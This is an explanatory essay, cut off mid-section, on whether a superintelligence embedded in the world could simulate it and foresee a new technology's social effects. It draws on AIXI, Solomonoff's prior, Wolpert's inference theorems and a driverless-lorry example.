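# Could a superintelligence simulate the whole world, and how far ahead could it see?

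## The argument in outline

The central claim of the bounded-simulation argument is that a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) inside the world can model only parts of it, such as a few sectors of an economy. It would learn what a new technology does to a society largely as people do, by watching over decades. This contradicts the common assumption that a clever enough machine could work out the social consequences of an invention before anyone builds it.

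It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. No machine inside the world can emulate all of it.
2. Such a machine must therefore use models of subsystems.
3. The effects of a new technology run through the parts of the world that those models leave out.
4. The machine must therefore observe those effects, and they take decades to appear.

Conclusion: even a superintelligence has limited foresight about new technology.

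### The terms

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined a superintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. This is still the usual definition, and *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) repeats it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) add that a superintelligence must obey the laws of physics, though it may have any amount of memory and computing power. They deliberately allow it this much because any limit that holds for such a machine also holds for weaker ones. In the bounded-simulation argument, a *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but bound by physical law.

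An *emulation* reproduces a system step by step in full detail. A *simulation* is any model of a system that someone runs forward in time, usually with detail left out. Weather forecasters simulate the atmosphere, but to emulate it they would have to track every molecule. By this definition, even a single equation for world population simulates the whole world, though very badly. The first premise is only that a machine could not emulate the world.

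A *subsystem model* covers one part of the world and treats the rest as fixed or reduces it to a simple summary. A bank's model of the housing market, for instance, may take next year's interest rate as given, without modeling the central bankers who will set it.

*Foresight* is skill at forecasting consequences. The *prediction horizon* is the time after which a forecast does no better than a simple baseline, such as the long-run average. Heninger and Johnson put the horizon for detailed weather forecasts at about ten days. Beyond that, a place's historical climate record is a better guide than the simulation. The horizon depends on the question being asked. Anyone can predict that Leeds will be warmer next July than in January, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a given day that month.

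### Where the premises come from

"Bounded-simulation argument" is a label of convenience, and no single author appears to have put all four premises together. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, came closest. In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he attacked the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly argued that even if a super AI could think instantly, experiments on living cells would still take months or years, because nobody can speed up a cell's slow metabolism. Scientists could speed up a computer model of the cell, but they would still have to check it against real cells in calendar time. Kelly (2017) later gave the reason, which is that a model runs faster than its subject only because it leaves something out. As modellers put the detail back, they approach a point at which reality runs faster than a complete simulation of it. This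 covers the first two premises and half of the fourth. But Kelly's examples are cancer, ageing, nuclear fusion and particle physics, and he does not extend the point to economies. He also offers the claim about complete simulations as a definition of reality, without deriving it.

Others have stated individual premises more carefully. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the plainest argument that emulating everything is impossible. A computer cannot simulate even the room it sits in in real time, because the room contains the computer, so the simulation would have to include a simulation of itself, and so on without end. David Wolpert's *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* gives a formal result about computers that never err. *Living Together* (2017) explains the need to use models by considering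 what Laplace's all-knowing intelligence would require. It would need a correct model of the universe, complete data and enough computation, and nobody can hope for any of these in a universe this complex.

*There is no hard takeoff* (2023), a blog post about getting rich, illustrates the claim that effects run through the parts of the world a model omits. If someone trains a huge model on the history of the stock market and trades on its forecasts, the model has to include the other computers in the market and the people who run them, because every hedge fund is already trying the same thing. The trader dominates only with more computing power than the rest of the market combined. A program that plays Go doesn't have this problem. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes a similar point about whole industries. If AI makes writing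 a hundred times faster but does nothing for construction, the economy may only double, because people still want buildings. A model of the writing trade alone could correctly forecast the hundredfold gain and still be misleading about the economy.

Helbing, a researcher at ETH Zurich, suggests in *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015) that the world might change faster than a superintelligence could learn about it and work out what that knowledge implies. He does not estimate either speed. He also expects methods that learn from past data to do badly at societal tipping points, which are the moments a planner most wants to foresee.

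The premise about decades is the most disputed of the four. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend it in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They argue that people and institutions change their habits slowly, and that new knowledge about society often requires experiments on people, which societies will not let anyone run in unlimited numbers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise expects the large economic changes to take a few decades. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the claim that its progress faces strict speed limits.

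### Driverless lorries

To illustrate the premises, suppose that driverless lorries enter an economy where people have always driven the freight. The direct effects are that moving goods costs less and drivers lose work. There are also indirect effects. Cheaper freight may change where firms put their warehouses and so where people live, some towns along the old routes may decline, and legislators will respond in some way to these changes.

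Suppose a superintelligence has an excellent model of the freight sector and of nothing else. The model covers lorries, depots, routes, wages, fuel and the demand for haulage.

| Effect | Does the freight model contain it? | What else it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Freight costs | Yes | Fuel and equipment prices, which the model takes as given |
| Drivers' jobs | In part | The work drivers do besides driving, and who else is hiring |
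| Where people live | No | House prices, other employers, family ties |
| Which towns decline | No | Roadside trade, local taxes, what else the town produces |
| What law follows | No; current law is an input | Accidents, lobbying, elections, courts |

Even the second row is harder than it looks. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy's account of American truck drivers, whose day includes inspecting the vehicle twice, securing the load, keeping food at the right temperature, making repairs, dealing with customers and paperwork, and spending hours shuffling around freight yards. Levy expects machines to take over these tasks much later than motorway driving. A model that equated a driver's job with driving would forecast too many job losses too soon.

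The parts of the world that a model omits also affect the part it covers. Suppose a haul costs £1,000, of which £400 pays the driver. A driverless lorry saves the £400 but adds £150 for equipment and remote supervision, so the haul now costs £750. A freight model predicts this correctly. Six years later, after a bad crash and a campaign by former drivers, the legislature requires a human attendant in every cab at the old wage. The haul now costs £1,150, more than it did before driverless lorries. The model is wrong even about freight costs, because it treated the law as fixed when driverless lorries themselves led to the law being changed.

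The obvious remedy is a wider model that includes housing and politics, but Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* shows why such a model would be hard to build and check. By 2021 Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulator was good because engineers could check it against the real miles, and it was weakest at imitating people. Properly simulating a police officer directing traffic would require simulating the officer's brain. The article also points out that a general planning an invasion cannot hold practice invasions to collect data. Similarly, nobody can collect data on the effects of driverless freight by running it for a few decades as practice.

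Railways offer a rough precedent. According to *Faster Than Life*, moving a ton of goods 30 miles overland in the United States once cost as much as shipping it 3,000 miles across the Atlantic. Anyone could see that steam would make land transport cheaper, and railway promoters in Britain announced that the horse was doomed. But on this account, nobody foresaw how large the change would be.

The argument so far does not establish that the indirect effects must be observed. An effect that runs through housing and politics may still be foreseeable, since a forecaster can use crude models of both. Heninger and Johnson allow that the statistics of a chaotic system (one in which small uncertainties grow exponentially) are often predictable even when nobody can predict its particular course. The step from the third premise to the fourth therefore needs the further claim that rough summaries of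 the omitted parts are too rough to predict the effects people care about. This is probably true of some effects and false of others. Economists can say something useful about how cheaper transport shifts population, but a crude model of politics probably can't predict the wording of a statute that a parliament will pass in fifteen years.

*The Structure of Opacity*, an essay on a personal website, defends the further claim by analogy with medicine. A drug's effect is the long-run behaviour of a whole body, and doctors run trials because nobody can deduce that behaviour from the molecules. The analogy is fair but limited, because a trial has many patients and a control group, while a country that adopts driverless lorries is like a single patient. If the claim is right, societies are therefore less able than doctors to find out what effects a change will have.

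### Events, probabilities and steering

Suppose that a hundred towns lie along the old freight routes. A machine might try to predict events by naming the towns that will have lost a third of their people by 2050. It might instead give each town a 30 per cent chance of such a loss. One town's decline would not confirm or refute this second forecast, which is accurate if about 30 of the 100 towns decline. A machine could achieve that accuracy without being able to name a single one of those towns in advance. Such a forecast may be all a government needs to set aside relief money, so an argument against predicting events is not necessarily an argument against useful foresight.

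Causing an event is different from predicting it. A machine that persuades a haulier to close its depot in a certain town doesn't need to predict the town's decline from afar, because it is causing that decline. It can also act, look at the result and correct course, as a driver does on a road whose bends are not all in view. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares separate predicting the world from steering it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that two excellent predictors will tend to agree, because there is only one reality to predict, but two excellent steerers may steer toward quite different outcomes. The bounded-simulation argument is about prediction. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman discuss the separate question of whether poor long-range prediction would also leave a machine with less power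 in an essay on the blog Windows on Theory.

### The weak and the strong reading

"Limited foresight" has a weak reading and a much stronger one. On the weak reading, some consequences of new technology will surprise a superintelligence. On the strong reading, it foresees long-run social change little better than well-equipped humans do.

The weak reading needs very little. If the machine cannot emulate the world, and if something it leaves out sometimes matters, then it will sometimes be wrong. Heninger and Johnson reach the same result from physics, since no instrument measures with perfect precision and chaotic systems magnify the error. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) reaches a related one from statistics. It treats prediction as the task of computing how probable a hypothesis H is given data D, by Bayes' rule:

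P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Once a machine has worked out exactly what its data and starting assumptions imply about the future, more intelligence can't improve its forecast unless the data or assumptions change.

The strong reading needs much more support, because it compares the machine with humans and the four premises do not. Every limit they describe also applies to humans, and more severely, since humans have less data and smaller models. The machine and humans can share these limits without performing equally, just as a grandmaster beats a novice at chess even though neither can calculate a game to its end.

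To establish the strong reading, one has to show that social forecasting has what Heninger and Johnson call a low ceiling, meaning that the task is too hard for even a superintelligence to be very good at it. One also has to show that humans are already close to that ceiling, and that a machine could not much shorten the wait for evidence, whether by noticing early signs that people miss or by speeding up the adoption of the technology itself.

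Narayanan and Kapoor come close to asserting the part about humans. They reject the usual notion of superintelligence, so they predict that AI in general will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", an unavoidable randomness, and that human forecasters are already near the limit this sets on accuracy. They concede that making the prediction precise takes care, for instance in deciding how much to allow for badly calibrated humans. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, argues that events have falsified their predictions about forecasting and persuasion or soon will. Even if the reply is right about elections, that would not settle the strong reading. An election has a date and a short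 list of candidates, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right. They get no such practice at predicting what will happen to a freight town over thirty years.

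## Idealised agents that know everything

Heninger and Johnson think that many people tacitly assume a superintelligence would have practically unlimited powers. Such a machine would resemble an *omniscient agent*, an idealised agent that knows every fact, or every logical consequence of what it knows, without effort. The best-known examples are Laplace's intelligence, the logically omniscient Bayesian and AIXI, which differ a good deal in what they are assumed to know or be able to do.

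| Ideal agent | Knowledge of the state of the world | Knowledge of the world's laws | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's intelligence | Everything, at one instant | Everything | Free |
| Logically omniscient Bayesian | Only what it has observed | A starting probability for each hypothesis, and all that follows | Free |
| AIXI | Only what it has perceived | That some program generates the world, probably a short one | Free |

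### Laplace's intelligence

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows, for a single instant, every force in nature and the situation of everything that exists, and that can analyse all this data. In the passage that Heninger and Johnson quote, this intelligence can describe the motion of the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula, and is uncertain of nothing, past or future. A modern reader has to take "situation" to include velocities, since positions and forces alone don't determine how things will move.

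Laplace also assumes that the laws of nature allow only one future, a question that Heninger and Johnson leave open. He thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from this ideal, though astronomy gave a feeble idea of it. The passage comes from an essay on probability, the tool for minds that lack complete knowledge.

Laplace's intelligence could predict the wording of a law on driverless lorries by tracking every particle in every legislator, without needing a freight model. This implies very little about what a machine with incomplete data could predict, because chaos turns even tiny gaps in the data into large errors.

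### Logical omniscience

A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs. If it knows the rules of chess, it knows at once whether White can force a win. A Bayesian agent of this kind starts with a probability for every hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule exactly, however long the calculation would take a real machine.

An idealised agent still has to get its facts by observing. Suppose it gives a freight town a 30 per cent chance of losing a third of its people, and then learns that the town's largest depot has closed. If such a closure is twice as likely in a town that will lose that many people as in one that won't, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 46 per cent. If the closure is equally likely either way, the estimate stays at 30 per cent however long the agent thinks.

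A student with a calculator would get the same answers. The ideal agent's advantage is that it can work out how likely the closure is under each hypothesis. A hypothesis may be a detailed theory of how hauliers, councils and families behave, and deriving its implications for one depot could take an enormous calculation.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also asks what unlimited computing power would make possible. He writes that playing chess optimally would become trivial, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not, because it is hard even to define those problems precisely, let alone to give an algorithm for them.

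No computer can be logically omniscient. Whether a program will ever stop depends only on its code and its input, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can answer that question correctly in every case.

Logical omniscience also leaves open where the starting probabilities come from. Bayes' rule only says how to revise them.

### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed an answer in 1964. Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips in place of a program. The starting probability of a string of data x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

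ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that only add idle bits to a shorter one. A particular 10-bit program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of turning up, and a particular 20-bit program has about a one in a million chance. Data that a short program can produce therefore get a high probability, which puts Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, into numerical form.

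To predict the next symbol, the agent discards every program whose output doesn't match what it has seen. It then combines the predictions of the remaining programs, giving shorter programs more weight. Hutter explains that after the first few digits of π, such a predictor gives a high probability to the correct next digit, because π has a simple structure that it can recognise.

Solomonoff also proved a limit on the predictor's total error. Suppose that some computable process generates a stream of bits. At step t, let μ_t be the true probability that the next bit is 0, and let ξ_t be the probability that the predictor gives. Then, up to an additive constant,

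Σ E[(ξ_t − μ_t)²] ≤ ½ ln 2 × K(μ), summed over all steps t

E is the average over the histories the process might produce, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum has infinitely many terms, but the right-hand side is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total squared error is at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to that total. On average, the predictor will therefore make at most about 35,000 such predictions, however long it runs.

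This guarantee is remarkable but poorly suited to foresight about technology. The errors can come at any time, and they may all come first. Making 35,000 bad predictions matters little to a predictor that reads a million bits a second, but it is far too many for someone studying transport revolutions, of which there have been only a handful. A society surely also takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, and the bound on errors grows with the length of the description. Hutter has a convergence result for longer stretches of the future, but it also holds only in the limit.

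Even after convergence, the predictor knows only the probabilities of outcomes. If the process is a series of fair coin tosses, its forecast settles at 50 per cent for heads, and it still can't predict how the next toss will land.

### AIXI

Hutter's agent AIXI uses the same idea to choose actions. It lives in cycles. In each cycle it acts and then perceives something, and part of what it perceives is a numerical reward. To choose its next action, AIXI takes the first step of whichever plan p maximises

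Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(p, q), summed over every program q that fits the history

Each program q is a possible environment. It fits the history if it would have produced exactly what AIXI has perceived, given AIXI's actions so far. V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect in that environment between now and a fixed horizon.

Suppose only two environments fit AIXI's observations so far, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter one gets four times the weight. A bold plan would earn a reward of 5 in the shorter environment and nothing in the longer one, while a cautious plan would earn 3 and 10. The bold plan scores 4 × 5 + 0 = 20 and the cautious one 4 × 3 + 10 = 22, so AIXI chooses the cautious plan. By construction, no agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting, but an agent built for one particular environment can still earn more than AIXI in that environment.

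AIXI starts with no facts about its environment and assumes only that the environment is computable. Hutter gives two examples of how this can hurt the agent. In one, the agent's first action is to press one of two buttons. One button brings a reward in every later cycle, and the other brings nothing forever. In another possible world, the effects are reversed. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in, so any fixed choice leaves it with no later reward in one of them. Hutter remarks that one shouldn't blame an agent too much for a single wrong decision made with too little information.

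In the other example, exactly one of N actions earns a reward, and the agent can only try them one after another. In the worst case it fails N − 1 times. If the right action takes 20 bits to specify, that is about a million failures, and greater intelligence doesn't reduce the number.

These examples support the bounded-simulation argument, because they show that even an ideal agent sometimes has to act and observe the result. But Hutter also points out that an agent's later errors depend on how much it still has to learn. If earlier observations have supplied 17 of the 20 bits, eight candidates remain and the agent fails at most seven times. Similarly, a superintelligence that had read everything people have written about railways and motorways would have less to learn about driverless lorries than AIXI has to learn about its environment in its first cycle.

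AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Hutter models the agent and the environment as two machines that exchange symbols, each with a work tape that the other cannot reach. Nothing in the environment can read AIXI's calculations, damage its hardware or compete for its electricity. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind count this among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it cannot model itself as part of one. They add that a 2025 extension of the theory addresses this problem by using a class of environments that can contain other universal agents.

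AIXI is incomputable because it would have to determine, for every program, whether that program will ever produce a given sequence of perceptions, and Turing's result rules this out. Hutter therefore constructed a bounded version, AIXItl. By his measure, it is at least as intelligent as any agent whose program is at most l bits long and runs for at most time t per cycle.

The agent's running time is of the order of t × 2^l. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* describes the best result as an agent that matches all rivals with time limit t while staying within t itself, but such an agent may not exist. A more realistic goal is an agent that needs a constant multiple of t, and here the constant is 2^l. For l = 300 bits, or about 38 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms.

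AIXItl needs so much computation because it is guaranteed to do at least as well as every rival within the limits. A machine without that guarantee can need far less, as every working AI system does. The amount of computation AIXItl needs is a good reason to think that nobody will ever run it on an interesting problem, but it is no evidence that practical machines must forecast badly.

### Three frames of a falling apple

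Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message" (2008) is about how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. In the story, humanity has an average IQ of 140 and receives about four million bits from flickering stars over a month and a half. The next batch takes ten years to arrive, which gives scientists time to work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. The humans represent an AI, and the slow-witted senders represent the people who built it.

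Yudkowsky claims that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might not judge the theory the most likely one, but it would be directly considering it. He accepts that data limit what anyone can learn, since one more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, but he argues that this limit lies far above anything humans achieve.

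Some arithmetic supports his case. Three uncompressed frames from a webcam, at 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, hold about 22 million bits. If a program for the laws of physics took 8,000 bits, the frames would hold more than 2,700 times as many.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replies that hardly any of those bits bear on gravity. A machine could learn a lot from the early frames, and might infer that there are objects, that they exist in three dimensions and that they can accelerate. After that the returns diminish quickly, and a better camera doesn't help if the extra detail is irrelevant.

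Too many laws fit the video. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. On video they fall side by side, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Their fall could have other explanations: the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the machine has to suppose that there is an object out of shot some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than an apple. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. One classic test measured, during a solar eclipse, how far the sun bends starlight. The angle is 1.75 arcseconds, or about a two-thousandth of a degree.

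titotal's best argument is a trick. The post includes a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, and near the end titotal reveals that both are computer graphics. The code behind them contains neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced either law from those pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

Titotal says the argument targets one interpretation of the passage, in which the machine gives Newtonian gravity a high probability and general relativity a decent one. Yudkowsky's wording is weaker. AIXI arguably satisfies it before seeing any frames, because it gives some weight to every computable law, including programs that calculate general relativity to any required precision. But that weight can be tiny. If two laws fit the frames equally well and one takes 200 more bits to write down, the longer one gets about 10^−60 of the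 other's weight, and more frames of the same kind won't change that ratio.

A defender could correctly reply that Solomonoff's prior counts a program's length and ignores its running time, so a theory that is slow to simulate may still count as simple. But program length also depends on the choice of universal computer. Genewein and colleagues note that theorists often treat this choice as irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. If the data can't distinguish two laws, the choice permanently affects their relative probabilities.

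The same distinction applies to foresight about technology. Yudkowsky is probably right that existing records contain much that nobody has noticed, and a superintelligence could extract it. If the way canal towns declined predicts which freight towns will decline, it might find the pattern in old census returns. But suppose two theories of politics make the same predictions about every vote on record and different predictions about how voters will react when a driverless lorry kills someone. Before any such crash, a better reasoner can weigh the two theories more sensibly, but it can't use the record to tell which is right.

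titotal concedes that a real AI would be nowhere near as short of data as the one with the webcam, and that it could work out the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. The objection is only that it couldn't do so without the experiments.

### Universal AI as an endpoint

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, place AIXI at the top of the Legg–Hutter scale, which scores an agent by its average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. They use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a system about as capable as a median human at most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) to mean one that exceeds large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. Universal AI, which they define using AIXI, learns more from its data than any ASI could, and ever more powerful ASIs can approach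 it without reaching it.

They set a high standard for ASI, which should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. This standard compares the system with people, so it doesn't settle how well the system would forecast. If ten thousand economists can't foresee which freight towns will decline, a system could outperform them and still foresee rather little. The words "virtually everything" also allow for a few tasks on which it has no great advantage.

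Nobody knows where humans fall on this scale. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubts that people are already close to the top but says he can't rule it out. The strong reading of the bounded-simulation argument depends on a narrower claim, that humans are near the limit at long-run social forecasting. An average over all computable tasks can't confirm or refute that claim.

Genewein and colleagues deny that ASI would be omniscient or omnipotent. The limits they list include the speed of light, the energy that computation uses, the finite precision of measurements and the existence of questions that no algorithm can answer. They also write that the physical world runs in real time, and so do experiments on anything that a machine can't simulate precisely enough, such as economies and societies. This limit is close to the fourth premise of the bounded-simulation argument.

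This supports the weak reading well but the strong one much less, because the paper also warns that such limits don't easily show whether a particular feat is possible. It lists curing ageing and simulating a full human brain among the feats the limits leave undecided, and forecasting the effects of a new technology seems to be another.

As Kelly argued, faster thinking doesn't remove the real-time limit. Hutter observes that speeding up an agent is, from the agent's point of view, like slowing down its environment. The agent can reflect more on each observation, but it gets fewer observations for each hour of thought. To a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a thirty-year wait to see what becomes of the freight towns would feel like thirty thousand years. It could re-examine its existing evidence during that time, but it would still have to wait for the next census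 to get new data.

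## Why a machine inside the world cannot copy all of it

AIXI can consider whole worlds because it isn't part of any of them. A real machine is an *embedded agent*, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. The paper argues that she must therefore be smaller than her environment, and so cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

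### A model that contains its modeller

A complete model of the world has to include the agent, and the agent includes the model, so the model would have to contain itself. The online version of *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." A computer that has to simulate its own room faces the same regress. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation* (2022) applies this regress to the universe and concludes that no computer can exactly simulate the universe from within.

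This proves less than it seems to, because a part can contain a complete description of the whole if the description is compact. Programmers write programs, known as quines, that print their own code. An English equivalent is:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction will write out the whole instruction, including the quotation. The instruction contains half of itself and a rule for rebuilding the rest, so it doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of itself, with a smaller copy inside that.

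The logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version of this trick, and Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, applies it to universes. He shows that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the entire universe, including the computer, so the regress alone doesn't make self-simulation impossible. The proof assumes that a computer could calculate the universe's future from a full description of its present, and that the universe can contain a computer whose memory its users can keep extending for as long as they need. Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe satisfies either assumption, or that known physics would let anyone build such a computer.

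Wolpert's simulation is useless for forecasting, however, because it runs more slowly than the universe. People watching it would see their own past, with a growing delay.

A machine inside the world couldn't simulate all of it faster than the world itself runs. Suppose the simulation ran at twice the speed of the world and wrote out each state in full. After one hour, the machine's memory would contain the state of the world at hour two. That state includes the machine's own memory at hour two, which contains the world at hour four, including a memory of the world at hour eight, and so on. The machine would have to fit this endless series into its memory within the first hour. A simulation running at half speed avoids this problem. Its memory at hour two contains the world at hour one, which includes a record of the world at half an hour, and so on back to the start, when the memory was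 empty.

Storing a description is therefore a different problem from running it, though storing one may also be impossible. A quine works because its code is short and regular. The laws of physics may also have a short description, but the current arrangement of matter probably doesn't. Fewer than one in 500 bit strings of any given length can be described in at least ten fewer bits. Although the world is much more orderly than a typical string, the random motion of its molecules isn't.

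MIRI concedes that an agent smaller than the world might still have the right model of it. The agent could know the true physics and the starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. The first premise of the bounded-simulation argument is therefore safest as a claim about speed: no machine inside the world can run an exact emulation of it ahead of events.

### Questions that defeat any predictor

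Wolpert has also proved limits that don't depend on speed or memory. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, describes any machine that predicts, observes or remembers as an *inference device*. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. In a history u, X(u) is the way someone has set up the device, including the question they ask it, and Y(u) is its answer, which is +1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be the thing to predict, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that

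Y(u) = +1 exactly when Γ(u) = γ, in every history u where X(u) = x

In the Greenwich example, one setup must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another must guarantee a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" The definition is broad enough to include a device that is right by accident.

The first theorem in Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) is that for every device there is some Γ that it doesn't infer. Wolpert proves this by letting Γ be Y, the device's own answer, and asking the device whether that answer is no. To be right, the device would need Y(u) = −Y(u), which is false whether Y(u) is +1 or −1.

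A question can defeat the device without mentioning it. In a clockwork universe, the laws of physics carry every possible state in which the device displays "yes" at 11 o'clock forward to a state at noon. Suppose someone asks the device at 10 o'clock whether the universe at noon will be *outside* this set of noon states. Whichever answer the device displays at 11 o'clock will be wrong, even though the question seems to be about the world at noon. This is true even in a finite universe without chaos, and even if the device has unlimited computing power. Writing the correct answer into its program doesn't help. Adding a second device to handle the questions that defeat the first doesn't help either, because the two together form a larger device, and there is also a question that it can't answer correctly.

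The second theorem is that two devices cannot both be infallible about each other, provided that the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. Suppose one device, Bob, is asked whether the other, Alice, is answering yes, while Alice is asked whether Bob is answering no. If they give the same answer, only Bob is right, and if they give different answers, only Alice is right, so one of them is always wrong. The superintelligences of two rival trading firms would be in this position.

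These theorems show that omniscience is impossible for a machine inside the world, but they are weak evidence about foresight. Wolpert writes that the limits are often "not relevant", because people usually care about particular questions, and for any single quantity there is some possible device that infers it. The theorems also rule out only a guarantee of being right. Both are consistent with a machine that errs once in a million predictions, so they support only the weak reading of the bounded-simulation argument.

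The awkward questions arise naturally when someone reacts to the machine's answer. MIRI gives the example of a map of a road that is still being built. If the builders respond to any map they see by deliberately building a different route, no map the cartographer shows them can be accurate. Most builders don't want to do this, but a legislator who reads a forecast that a town will decline may well try to prevent the decline.

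### The universe as a computer

In 2002, the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated how much computation the universe could have performed since the Big Bang. Quantum mechanics sets a maximum rate at which any system can change from one distinguishable state to another, and that rate is proportional to the system's energy. Using the universe's energy and age, Lloyd estimated about 10^120 elementary operations on about 10^90 bits, with gravity left out of the bit count. One of his interpretations was that an exact simulation of the universe would need at least that many operations and bits.

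The limit is proportional to energy, so a machine made from a millionth of the universe's energy can perform at most a millionth as many operations as the whole universe in the same time. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) cites Lloyd's work to argue that even a far more advanced civilisation could not accurately simulate every physical event in its universe up to the appearance of its ancestors, and would have to approximate.

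But the same physics allows an enormous amount of computation for simulating anything smaller than the whole world. Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter could in principle perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would be as hot as a thermonuclear explosion. Still, the physical limits that rule out a copy of everything do not rule out a detailed copy of human society.

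### Systems without shortcuts

An astronomer can work out where Mars will be in fifty years without working out where it will be on every day until then. In the 1980s Stephen Wolfram argued that many systems allow no such shortcut. He called them *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find their state after a million steps is to carry out all million steps, or to do an equivalent amount of computation.

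A fast computer might still predict slow parts of the world, because it can carry out a million steps of a slow process long before the process itself does. It can't do this for the whole world, because its own steps are among those it would have to reproduce. Human brains are among the slow parts. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while an ordinary chip goes through billions of cycles.

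Giving up detail may also allow shortcuts. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found such shortcuts in elementary cellular automata, Wolfram's favourite systems. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of black and white cells that all update together, step by step. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, reduced each block to a single summary cell, and searched for a rule that the summary cells would follow exactly. Replacing many small details with a few summary quantities in this way is called *coarse-graining*. It worked for many of the automata, including one that can in principle carry out any computation and is therefore irreducible. They concluded that some irreducible systems become predictable at the coarse level.

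Rule 146 illustrates the method. Under this rule, a cell turns black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it turns white. If the cells start with random colours, the pattern looks like static on an old television.

Suppose we now divide the row into blocks of three and record only whether each block is entirely black. Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine three steps earlier. So after three steps, a block is entirely black exactly when it and the block on each side were entirely black at the start. We can therefore tell whether a block will be entirely black after 3n steps without running the automaton, by checking whether it and the n blocks on each side are entirely black now.

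The forecast is exact but not very informative. With random colours, one block in eight starts out entirely black. For a block to be entirely black after 15 steps, 11 neighbouring blocks must all start out that way, which has a chance of about one in 8.6 billion. So the forecast is almost always "not entirely black", which leaves out nearly everything happening in the row.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's result therefore weakens any argument that infers unpredictability directly from irreducibility, but the predictable summaries may not be the ones people want. In the freight example, the total tonnage on the roads may be predictable even if the fate of a particular town is not.

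### Eight billion brains

A forecaster does not need to track every molecule to predict how driverless lorries will affect society. An obvious compromise is to emulate the people and simplify everything else.

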